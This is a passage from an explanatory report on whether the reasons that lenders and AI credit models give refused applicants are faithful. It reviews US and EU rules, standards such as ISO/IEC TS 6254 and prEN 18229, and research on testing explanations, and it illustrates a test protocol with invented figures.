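| Debt | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Credit history | 10 | 30 | 25 |

She lost 20 points on credit history and 15 on debt compared with applicants who barely passed, so credit history comes first. Compared with all applicants, she lost 15 on credit history and 25 on debt, so debt comes first, even though the model and its decision are the same. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so with a dozen factors, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons she sees.

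The lender's rule in the earlier example does not assign separate points to debt and credit history, because each matters only in combination with the other. A lender with such a model would need another way to rank the factors, such as Shapley values. Shapley values also depend on what the applicant is compared with, so a lender that lists only the main reasons in its letter could include credit history as a joint main reason or omit it.

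The letter does not have to tell the applicant how to get a different result. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "limited credit experience" can be an acceptable reason even if the lender does not say how long a history she would need. Telling her how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested, would give her more to act on.

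### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, issued two circulars on how they apply to complex models, the first in May 2022. As the ABA Banking Journal reported in *CFPB to lenders* (2022), lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds in *CFPB Circular 2022-03* that this applies even if the lender cannot identify the reasons.

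In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. This may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The footnote made the accuracy of explanation methods a legal issue for lenders, but the circular did not specify how to validate these methods.

The second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), addressed the sample forms. Lenders may not rely on the checklist if the listed reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused the applicant. For example, if a model used data on where people shop and that was the real reason for a refusal, ticking "limited credit experience" would not be enough.

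Neither circular still stands. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as its list *Withdrawn Guidance* shows, along with 65 other documents. According to the notice quoted in the Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it remains after the withdrawal. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to other matters: indirect discrimination, special credit programmes and deadlines for small-business lending. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in lawsuits. A court might find the circulars'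 arguments persuasive, and the CFPB can still enforce the Act and Regulation B.

### Guidance for banks on managing their models

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want to know whether a bank understands and controls these same models well enough to avoid serious losses. US supervisors set out their expectations in 2011 and replaced them on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies involved, describes the new text in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

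The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those they buy from other companies. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

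The guidance excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank programmed the earlier lender's table directly, the table might not count as a model, whereas a neural network that had learned the same rule from data would. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. A language model that screened loan applications would therefore fall outside the guidance, but Regulation B would still require the bank to give accurate reasons for each refusal.

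The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 text was poorly suited to language models, but criticises the agencies for putting nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor such systems. The agencies plan to seek public comments on banks' use of AI, including the two excluded kinds.

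Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued a guideline on model risk that takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, July 2026) reported that these institutions had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

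Both countries' guidance is about satisfying a supervisor, who has more time and expertise than a refused applicant. A model can also pass validation without any evidence that its explanations are correct. A bank can check its model's predictions against which borrowers later defaulted and find that the model predicts well, while its letters to refused applicants still give the wrong reasons.

### How wrong explanations come to light

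CK's case came to light because the agency's information contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score with an equally false account of the calculation, she would have had little reason to suspect anything. Complaints therefore tend to expose implausible explanations and miss plausible but unfaithful ones. Complaints are also slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found the agency's information inadequate, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling.

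Nobody can estimate from such cases how often explanations are wrong, because the people who sue are not representative of everyone who receives an explanation. None of these laws or guidelines requires companies to check a random sample of their explanations and report how many were accurate.

Individual cases can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. A deletion test checks whether an explanation fits a given model. In CK's case, the agency appears to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal. An explanation of that other result could have passed every faithfulness test even though it was the wrong one to send her.

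## What the published standards and drafts say

The laws on credit decisions require a company's reasons to be accurate but do not specify how to check them. Legislators often leave that kind of detail to technical standards. Several standards bodies have written documents on explaining AI decisions, but none of the published ones discussed here sets a minimum accuracy for explanations.

### The international guide to methods

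The international standards organisations ISO and IEC jointly published TS 6254 in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Of their documents, it deals most directly with explanation methods. TS stands for technical specification, which a standards body publishes when a field is not ready for a full international standard. The stated aim of TS 6254 is to help people choose explanation methods and comply with regulations.

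| Part | Subject | First page |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 3 | Definitions of 30 terms | 1 |
| Clause 6 | Why users, developers, auditors and others want explanations | 6 |
| Clause 7 | What to consider at each stage of a system's life | 9 |
| Clause 8 | Properties for classifying methods | 15 |
| Clause 9 | The methods | 23 |
| Annex A | Related concepts | 48 |
| Annex B | Illustrations of the methods' properties | 51 |
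| Annex C | Concerns and limitations | 61 |

A lender could use clause 8 to describe the explanation it needs, such as one for a reader without technical expertise, and how complete and deep it should be. The clause also sorts explanations by form, such as numbers, text or examples. Clause 9 groups the methods into families, including post-hoc explanations, readable models, empirical analysis (such as studying a model's errors), and systems designed to produce reasons along with their answers.

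The methods take up about 25 pages, and the part on evaluating explanations takes up about two. That part is in clause 7, which separates two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is evaluating the component that produces the explanations, which for the lender means checking its refusal letters. The second is using explanations to evaluate the whole system, for example to look for faults in the credit model. Errors in the first task can affect the second, because a wrong explanation can lead the developer to look for a fault that does not exist. ISO/IEC describes clause 7 as guidance, so a lender can follow it without having passed a test.

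Annex C, on limitations, is informative, which means it gives background and sets no requirements. The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 divides it into human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and the communication of explanations. Its headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and information overload. Experiments with people support some of these concerns. For example, the apartment-price study supports the concern about information overload.

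### An explanation need not be faithful

TS 6254 defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. How strict this definition is depends on what "reasons" means, and ISO/IEC uses the word for both rationales and justifications.

| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | The lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Information on which the decision was based | The model refused her because of high debt and a short credit history |
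| Justification | Information sufficient to choose the decision | Her repayments would exceed the limit in the lender's policy |
| Explanation | A rationale or justification expressed so that people can understand it | A letter giving either of these |
| Interpretation | A person's understanding of a rationale or justification | What she concludes from the letter |

A note to the definition of justification states that a justification identifies relevant causes "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". Suppose a lender's model refused an applicant because of her neighbourhood. Her repayments would also have exceeded the policy limit, but the model did not use them. A letter about the repayments would give sufficient grounds for refusal in words she can understand, so it would meet the definition of an explanation even though it is not faithful. ISO/IEC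 had circulated the same definitions of rationale, justification and explanation in the March draft and published them without substantive change.

There is a case for including justifications. In the chess experiment, people who read the handwritten explanations did better on later puzzles than people who read empty ones, even though the explanations did not describe how the program chose its moves. Someone who wants to learn chess, or to know whether a diagnosis is medically sound, may not care how the program reached its answer.

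However, justifications do not suit every purpose that ISO/IEC lists. It expects explainability to help people find out what caused a wrong decision, check that the system decided for the right reasons, and become more confident in the system. The first two purposes require a rationale. A justification alone can raise confidence, but a convincing letter can do so even if it is false.

A passage on end users, such as loan applicants, also gives faithfulness a lower priority. ISO/IEC notes that several paths may lead from an input to an output, and that an explanation can pick out the aspects a person controls. Such an explanation can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. This is harmless if it means only that a lender may tell a refused applicant just about her debt, which is a real cause and the one she can act on. But the passage does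 not limit how much faithfulness a lender may give up.

ISO/IEC intends TS 6254 to help companies comply with regulations. But the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and US lenders must describe the factors they actually considered. A lender that sent only a justification could satisfy the definition in TS 6254 and still break either rule.

The distinction could also help regulators, since a rule that required "a rationale" would exclude letters that give only a justification. It would still allow incomplete rationales. A rationale for a single decision has to identify only one or more of the causes, so a letter to the refused applicant could cite only "high debt". ISO/IEC treats completeness as a separate property in clause 8.

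### Terms for checking an explanation

Faithfulness is not among the 30 defined terms, although the passage on end users relies on the word. The closest defined term is behavioural accuracy, which compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions.

The lender's rule shows how far this can be from faithfulness. In the earlier example, 10% of the population have high debt and, independently, 90% have a short history. The explanation "the model refuses people with high debt" is wrong only about people with high debt and a long history, who make up 1% of the population. It therefore matches 99% of the decisions, even though it omits half of the rule. A claim that the model approves everyone would match 91%, because the model refuses only 9%.

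Even an explanation that predicts every decision correctly can name an input that the model never used. If monthly repayments rise and fall exactly with debt, an explanation based on repayments and credit history could do this for a model that uses debt instead of repayments. The definition could still be the start of a useful test, but somebody would have to specify which applicants to test the explanation on, what simple rule to compare it with, and how close a match is good enough.

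ISO/IEC defines simulatability as people's ability to apply the given criteria mentally and obtain the output. This is stricter than requiring people only to predict the output, because a correct guess made without the explanation would not count.

Another pair of definitions separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one whose structure does not make its decision process intelligible. If a software company kept the lender's four-row table on its own server, the table would be closed to outsiders but not opaque. A large language model whose weights anyone can download is not closed, but it is still opaque. An auditor can get into a closed box with a court order or a contract, but needs an explanation method to understand an opaque one.

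### European drafts for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, run a joint committee that is writing standards to support the AI Act. Its 18229 series, *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers logging in part 1, transparency in part 2 and human oversight in part 3. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

Older references to the series can be misleading because the committee has rearranged it. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, lists 18229-2 as a document on accuracy and robustness. As late as March 2026, *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gave part 3 the title "Transparency and human oversight".

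Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet dated July, lists all three parts as under development. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a 3 November article by the German engineering association VDE, still calls part 2 a draft and gives no completion date. DIN (2026) published the draft of part 3 on 7 August and accepted public comments until 7 October.

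Unlike TS 6254, the two drafts are meant to contain requirements. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope of part 2 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for comments, gives the same description for human oversight. Both parts are primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A loan applicant would therefore benefit only indirectly, through whatever the provider builds into the system that the loan officer uses.

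The contents list that DIN published for part 3 includes several headings related to explanations:

- Awareness of automation bias
- Testing for automation bias
- Output interpretation support for designated persons
- Training material for designated persons

The first three all begin on page 21, so the part on testing is less than a page long. Its title does not specify whose reliance the provider must test, on what task, or what result would count as a failure. These details matter because the experiments on meals and beer reviews found that explanations could make people miss more of an AI's mistakes. Other headings cover how a designated person can disregard, override or reverse an output, or move the system to a safe state. An annex relates the draft to the AI Act's requirements.

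The comments may not change the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional and temporary procedure to speed up AI standards. Under this procedure, if the enquiry is positive and the members skip the formal vote, the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the procedure applies to part 3, a serious flaw that a reviewer found in the test for automation bias might not be corrected until the second edition.

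The faster procedure seems to produce standards quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286, a quality management standard, and the Luxembourg data sheet lists it as published by July 2026. At the same pace, part 3 could appear in spring 2027, before the AI Act's rules on human oversight begin to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. But one precedent is weak evidence, and quality management was probably easier to agree on because companies in many industries already have standards for it.

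Outsiders have trouble following this work. The German edition of the part 3 draft costs at least €105.20, and ISO/IEC charges 204 Swiss francs for TS 6254. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Documentation of the whole system

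ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is a full international standard, and CEN and CENELEC have adopted it unchanged as the European standard *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025). It classifies the information an organisation could disclose about an AI system, from its effects on society to the origin of its training data. For a credit model, this would include the intended uses, the type of algorithm, the inputs and the measured performance. The contents list has no heading for explanations of individual decisions.

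The standard gives the organisation a lot of choice. Each listed element is useful in some cases, but not all of them apply to every system, and an organisation may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each. It does not have to release proprietary source code, for example. A lender that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can refer to that model's documentation and write its own account of the complete system. An auditor could learn from these documents which model the lender runs and who built it, which would have been a useful start in the case of the Austrian credit agency.

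Standards bodies do not agree on what transparency means. In ISO/IEC 12792, a system is transparent if appropriate information is "made available" to the people concerned. TS 6254 adapts an almost identical definition but replaces "made available" with "communicated". A lender that posted its documentation on an obscure web page might meet the first definition but not the second. VDE uses a third definition, from an ISO/IEC report on software testing, which defines transparency as the level of access to the algorithm and data. A company could communicate a great deal about its system without giving any such access.

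DIN SPEC 92001-3 is a guide to methods for explaining AI models throughout their life cycle. DIN (2023) presents it as a basis on which others could formulate requirements, and states that it is "not a requirements specification" itself. A newer German document, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena et al., 2026), covers transparency, which TS 6254 treats as a separate concept from explainability.

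### Principles and levels

In 2021, NIST published four principles of explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the reasons should be understandable to the people who receive them, and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

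NIST treats giving an explanation and the accuracy of that explanation as separate principles, whereas TS 6254 combines them. A system can satisfy NIST's first principle by giving any reason, even a wrong one. NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can explain a wrong decision correctly. However, NIST acknowledged that researchers were still developing ways to measure the accuracy of explanations. The principles are also not a standard, so nobody can certify a system against them.

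IEEE 7001-2021, from an international association of engineers, comes closest to a test. It covers autonomous systems, including robots and software that makes decisions, and sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, such as users and accident investigators. At one level, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at the next they can also ask what it would do in a given situation, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. An assessor can check fairly easily whether a system has these functions.

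It is harder to check whether the answers are true. IEEE defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action, which would exclude a deliberately false letter. But a lender could pass on an unfaithful explanation from its software in good faith if nobody noticed the error.

| Document | Defines terms | Prescribes a process | Names methods | Sets a test with a pass mark |
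|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Yes | No, gives guidance | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Yes | No, lists information to consider | No | No |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Provides a conceptual basis | No, gives guidance | Yes | No |
| NIST's four principles | Yes | No | Yes, as examples | No |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Yes | Yes, for specifying and assessing transparency | No | For the presence of functions, not the accuracy of explanations |

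Among these documents, only NIST's principle of explanation accuracy clearly rules out the letter in the earlier example, in which a lender wrongly gives low income as the reason for refusal. The principle includes no way to detect the error. Under TS 6254, the letter could count as a justification if such an income would be sufficient grounds for refusal. The letter would not clearly breach any requirement in ISO/IEC 12792 or the DIN guide. The lender could meet an IEEE level by answering the applicant's questions promptly, provided that it believed its own answers.

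## What an evaluation standard could test

A standard would have to test the explanation itself to catch a letter that wrongly gives low income as the reason for a decision. Researchers have proposed several parts of such a test but have tried few of them outside their own papers.

### Proposals so far

The least demanding proposal concerns documentation. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose that anyone who introduces a metric fill in a short template, called an evaluation card. The card would state which property the metric measures, what it assumes, when it fails and which other metrics disagree with it. It would also describe how a method could score well without giving better explanations. An auditor who received a score from a lender could look up the card to see what the score does not measure.

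Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in one example card, for the deletion test. They warn that an explanation could score well just by picking pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. Readers could also misread the score, because a high score is good on this card but a low score is good in the usual version of the test, and the template has no field for stating which direction is better. The cards include no pass mark. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest introducing the cards at workshops first and adding them to the checklists that conferences already use.

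Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote their checklist for papers that propose explanation methods. It has five points:

- a precise definition of what the explanation is for
- claims that an experiment could refute
- a test of faithfulness that fits the definition
- a concrete use
- a trial with the intended users in the intended setting

Where a trial is impossible, they accept an automated metric that researchers have validated for the same task. For each point, they cite papers that meet it, but they concede that perhaps no paper meets all five.

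In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call for metrics that companies could use to show compliance with laws such as the AI Act. They want a common set of metrics for properties such as faithfulness, separate ones for each industry, and results that nobody can change by adjusting the settings. They do not propose a specific metric or threshold.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, starting from ChatGPT's estimates and revising them against the literature. They then scored the methods on each part of the AI Act by averaging the ratings for the properties that part seems to require. SHAP scored 0.80 out of 1 for the right to an explanation in Article 86, and the same formula gives LIME 0.40.

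These scores may help a lender choose a method, but they cannot be used to certify the lender's letters. The ratings only compare the ten methods with one another, and Sovrano and colleagues have not yet tried the scheme on systems in use. Some ratings are also doubtful. For example, SHAP got full marks for ignoring only irrelevant inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an input with a share of zero can still affect the output.

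*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes defining an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps someone understand. The paper presents this definition as a step towards certification but gives no way to measure the gain in understanding. Correctness would follow from a provably correct model of the system, which engineers might have for a traffic controller but not for a neural network trained on data.

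*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes validating explanation methods for one purpose at a time. Developers would ask users what they need to know, turn the answer into a formal problem and design a method to solve it. They would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data for which the correct explanation is already known. They would work on qualities such as robustness only after these steps.

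An example from medicine shows why an explanation's purpose matters. Suppose blood pressure is a sign of a disease but also rises with age, which is unrelated to the disease. A good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. An explanation that attributes much of the prediction to age is then true of the model, but a doctor might conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. A deletion test would not reveal this misunderstanding, because removing age makes the predictions worse.

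Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, built a prototype for testing methods on data with known reasons. Researchers upload the code of an explanation method, and the platform runs it on test images that it keeps secret. In one set of images, shapes from the game Tetris determine the right label. One of the scores is

score = importance given to the shapes / total importance given to the image

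A leaderboard then compares the method with earlier ones. Clark and colleagues had tried the prototype on one of three planned image collections, and Germany's national metrology institute was to host it. However, a model might use the background to correct the brightness of the shapes, as the medical model uses age. A faithful explanation would then include the background and lose points. EXACT therefore tests whether an explanation identifies the parts of an image that predict the label, whereas the explanation in a refusal letter has to describe the model accurately.

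### A protocol for refusal letters

A standard could combine these proposals. The protocol below is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

The test case is a version of the lender's rule that treats women worse. The lender refuses applicants who have both a short credit history and high debt, defined as monthly repayments above 40% of income for women and 50% for men. The explanation method is a counterfactual search that suggests only changes to debt, because applicants can act on those. A woman with a short history and repayments of 45% gets a letter that reads, "We would have approved you if your repayments had been no more than 40% of your income."

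1. State the claim and the audience. Haufe and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues both start here. The claim is that the current model will approve an applicant who makes the change in the letter, if nothing else about her differs. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), a template for quality checks during development, includes the purpose of an explanation. The claim does not promise that she will be able to repay the loan, since Haufe and colleagues warn that changing an input can change a prediction without changing the real outcome.

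2. Plant the reasons. Testers take past applications with ten inputs, label them by the two-limit rule and train a neural network on them. They check that the network follows the rule, then produce letters for 1,000 refused applicants. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) recommends realistic simulations of this kind for each field.

3. Make the named change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended answering a specific question by running the model on altered inputs. The testers set each applicant's repayments to the figure in the letter, and the network approves 970 of the 1,000. In the other 30 cases, the program had rounded the limit up.

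4. Repeat the test under other conditions. The testers slightly change inputs that should not matter, restart the search from other random points and measure the size of a change differently. For an attribution method, they would also vary the baseline. Sovrano and colleagues gave counterfactual searches their lowest mark for stability because the suggestions can change from run to run. In the worst condition, 940 letters are right.

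5. Compare the letters with random ones. Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often struggle to beat random explanations. Here, letters that name one of the ten inputs at random and give it a random new value are right in 160 cases.

6. Run a trial with the people who will use the letters, as Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend. Half of 200 applicants get the real letter, and half get an empty one stating that they did not meet the lending criteria. Each then picks which of four revised applications would succeed. With the real letter, 84% choose correctly, compared with 31% with the empty one. A trial with loan officers should also include mistaken refusals. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study in which experts assessed explanations of credit decisions, used both correct and mistaken ones.

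7. Report every setting and result, including the worst. A card like the one Gipiškis and Kurasova propose could accompany the report.

### The same letter for an auditor

These results would give the lender good evidence that its letters tell applicants what to change. Now suppose the lender shows the woman's letter to an auditor as evidence that sex played no part in her refusal. Of the 1,000 refused applicants, 400 are women, and 150 of those have repayments between 40% and 50%. The lender would have approved all 150 if they had been men. For the auditor's purpose, a letter about one of these women is right only if it mentions sex.

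| Invented results | "Tell the applicant what to change" | "Show the auditor that sex played no part" |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 1,000 refusals | 150 refusals that depended on sex |
| Right letters | 970 | 0 |
| Right letters in the worst condition | 940 | 0 |
| Right letters if they name an input at random | 160 | 15 |

The method never suggests changing the applicant's sex, which makes it useful to her but is also why it fails the auditor. A lender with a 40% limit for everyone would send her the same letter, so the auditor could not tell the two lenders apart. Comparing many letters sent to women and men would reveal the two limits, but that is a different method and would need its own test.

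If sex is one of the model's inputs, the auditor does not need the letters. She can rerun the 400 women's applications with only the sex changed, and the network will approve 150 of them.

This does not work if the model never receives the applicant's sex but uses something related to it, such as part-time work. Attributions can also miss this kind of discrimination. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a network trained on the Adult dataset, census records used to predict income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper suggests that race influenced the predictions indirectly through related inputs.

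A large share for a protected attribute can mislead in the opposite direction. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model might use sex to remove the irrelevant influence of sex on another input, as the medical model uses age. Retraining can also change how closely related inputs rank in importance, so Caraker and colleagues warn that two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model design, trained on the same data, relies on a protected attribute.

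So the auditor's claim needs a definition before anyone can test it. "Sex played no part" could mean that sex is not an input, that changing only the recorded sex never changes a decision, or that women and men with similar finances get the same decisions. A model can satisfy the first two and fail the third. Gideon and John (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warn that a system can pass every fairness audit based on post-hoc explanations and still be "profoundly unfair". They regard inspection of the model and its training data as stronger evidence, but argue that even this cannot settle the matter without causal assumptions.

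### Where pass marks could come from

The protocol does not determine whether 970 correct letters out of 1,000 are enough. A method could easily beat the random letters' score of 160 and still mislead hundreds of people.

A pass mark could come from the law. Sovrano and colleagues expect lawyers and engineers to agree on minimum scores for each property, and suggest that court decisions could help decide how much weight each property gets. So far, the rules on credit decisions require accurate reasons but don't set a minimum score.

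A regulator could instead start from the harm. If a lender refuses 100,000 people and 3% of the letters are wrong, 3,000 people could pay down their debts and still not qualify. The regulator could weigh that against the cost of better letters. The calculation would differ for the auditor, because one missed rule can affect every woman who applies.

Trials could also find the error rate at which letters stop being useful on average. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat a metric as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts how well people do a particular task. Testers could give groups of participants letters with different error rates and see at what rate they do no better than with an empty letter. Staying below that rate would not make a false letter acceptable to the person who receives it.

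A pass mark also needs a sample size. If testers find no errors in 30 randomly chosen letters, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 letters without an error.

### Access and cost

Testers can plant reasons without access to the lender's model, because they need only the explanation program. To check letters about real decisions, they must be able to run the lender's model on altered applications. The applicant can run neither test, so she depends on a regulator or auditor.

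Detecting some faults requires more access than that. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a sound model and a compromised one can give identical results on every test case. Suppose the application form has a field for a new branch of the bank that is always zero in the test data. One model ignores the field, while the other gives it a large weight. The two models have the same accuracy and confidence until the branch opens. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such faults requires evidence about how it reaches its decisions.

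Companies often refuse to reveal a model's weights. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest auditing on the company's premises, depositing the weights with a third party, or running the tests in a secure enclave (protected hardware that keeps the weights secret). Their proof, however, covers only checks on sampled cases. A tester who could submit invented applications might also find the fault if she thought to switch the field on.

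Some steps take far more time and money than others. One organisation could build the planted models for many lenders to use. Computing explanations can be slow, and *FairLint-DL* reports that the running time of one common SHAP program grows with the square of the number of inputs. A lender could repeat the automated steps whenever it retrains its model, and repeat the more expensive trial with people only when the letters or their readers change.

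### From planted cases to real ones

Haufe and colleagues accept that tests with planted reasons can only partly validate an explanation method, because no test can cover every real situation. They consider such tests most useful for exposing failures.

More realistic test cases can make planted reasons more like real ones. One of the collections planned for EXACT uses real brain scans with artificial lesions, and the model has to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. Past loan applications with a planted rule are the financial equivalent. Results from brain scans may not carry over to loans. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that the effect of inputs like age in the medical example may differ considerably between fields.

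How testers planted the habits strongly affected the success rate in the audits of language models. A standard could therefore require several kinds of planted rule, including one in which the model uses part-time work as a proxy for sex.

The gap is much less serious for the applicant's claim, because testers can make the change named in a real letter and run the lender's actual model without knowing how it works. They cannot check "sex played no part" as directly when the model relies on related inputs, so the evidence for that claim depends much more on the planted cases.

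### Gaming a fixed test

One objection is that companies will learn to score well on any fixed test without improving their explanations. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how easy this can be. They compared three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, using a deletion-type test in which lower scores are better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, plain gradients did best, with 20.2 against 25.2 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP did best, with 19.3 against 23.0. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing among settings common in the literature.

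As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks. They used 18 settings for each dataset, combining three sizes of deletion, three kinds of replacement and the choice of whether to rescale the attributions. Across four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41, where 0 is best. The ranks varied so much between settings that LRP's lead over KernelSHAP means little. Wickstrøm and colleagues concede that the computation required grows quickly, and that a poor choice of "reasonable" settings could make manipulation easier.

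Hidden test data, as in EXACT, stop developers from fitting their methods to the answers. But anyone who can submit a method many times can learn from the scores, so the organisers would have to limit attempts and replace the test cases regularly.

Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. In the medical example, deletion and ROAR would both give a high score to an explanation that highlights age, so the doctor could still misread the explanation even though the measures agree.

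Seth and Sankarapu call for regular validation and deliberate attempts to defeat the metrics. If testers revised a test in response, scores from different years would be hard to compare unless they ran some methods on both the old and new versions.

A test that checks the claim itself is harder to game, because the simplest way to make more letters lead to approval is to make them accurate. But a letter could still pass by suggesting a larger change than necessary, since almost any model will approve an applicant who clears all her debts. Testers should therefore compare each suggested change with the smallest one they can find. A letter telling the woman with repayments of 45% to reduce them to 10% would be accurate, but she would have to pay off far more than the lender's rule requires.

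## How standards could decide which methods become usual

A good test for explanations will change little if companies have no reason to use it. Standards can give them one by affecting how much it costs to choose one explanation method over another. A standard can also favour a method by accident, even if it contains no test for explanations.

### What a cited standard would mean for one provider

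From December 2027, the AI Act will require a company that sells credit-scoring software to lenders to design it so that loan officers can interpret the output. Such a company might be choosing between two explanation tools: a free attribution package that its engineers already know, and a counterfactual search that it would first have to test on planted rules and with loan officers.

Article 40 of the Act could influence this choice through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this presumption of conformity means that public authorities would have to prove that the system does not comply. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has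 to show that its system meets the requirements in another way.

| | No cited standard | Cited standard that requires documentation | Cited standard with a test and a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company has to show | That its explanations meet the Act | That it recorded its method and settings | That its explanations passed |
| Who has the burden of proof | The company | The authority | The authority |
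| Tool it will probably choose | The free package | The free package | The cheapest one that passes |

Both standards in the table are hypothetical. Without a standard, the company would probably use the free package, since practitioners often choose methods for convenience. It would then run some legal risk. A documentation standard would remove much of that risk without improving the explanations. The company would have a reason to pay for a better tool only if the standard included a test that rewarded better explanations.

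The presumption does not cover a refused applicant's right to an explanation, which is in Article 86. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which include the duties towards loan officers. A lender would probably still write its letters to applicants with whatever tool came with the software, so the standard could determine what explanations applicants receive without giving any assurance that those explanations satisfy their right.

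The European Commission reviews each standard before citing it, using a checklist described in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. The standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suited to showing compliance with the law. A clause that told providers to use "an appropriate explanation method" should fail the wording requirement. ISO/IEC's TS 6254 would have the same problem, because it only gives guidance.

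### Certificates, defaults, definitions and lists

Buyers can ask for compliance with a standard even where the law does not require it. A bank that cannot judge explanation tools itself may ask suppliers for a certificate showing that their tools meet the standard. Public buyers in the EU who refer to a standard in a tender must also accept equivalent solutions, but a supplier with an unusual method has to prove that the method is equivalent.

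Buyers may not learn what they need to know from a certificate. Companies can get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The European Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and their management systems have different aims. A bank that asked a supplier for this certificate would learn little about whether the supplier met the Act, and less about whether the supplier's explanations were true.

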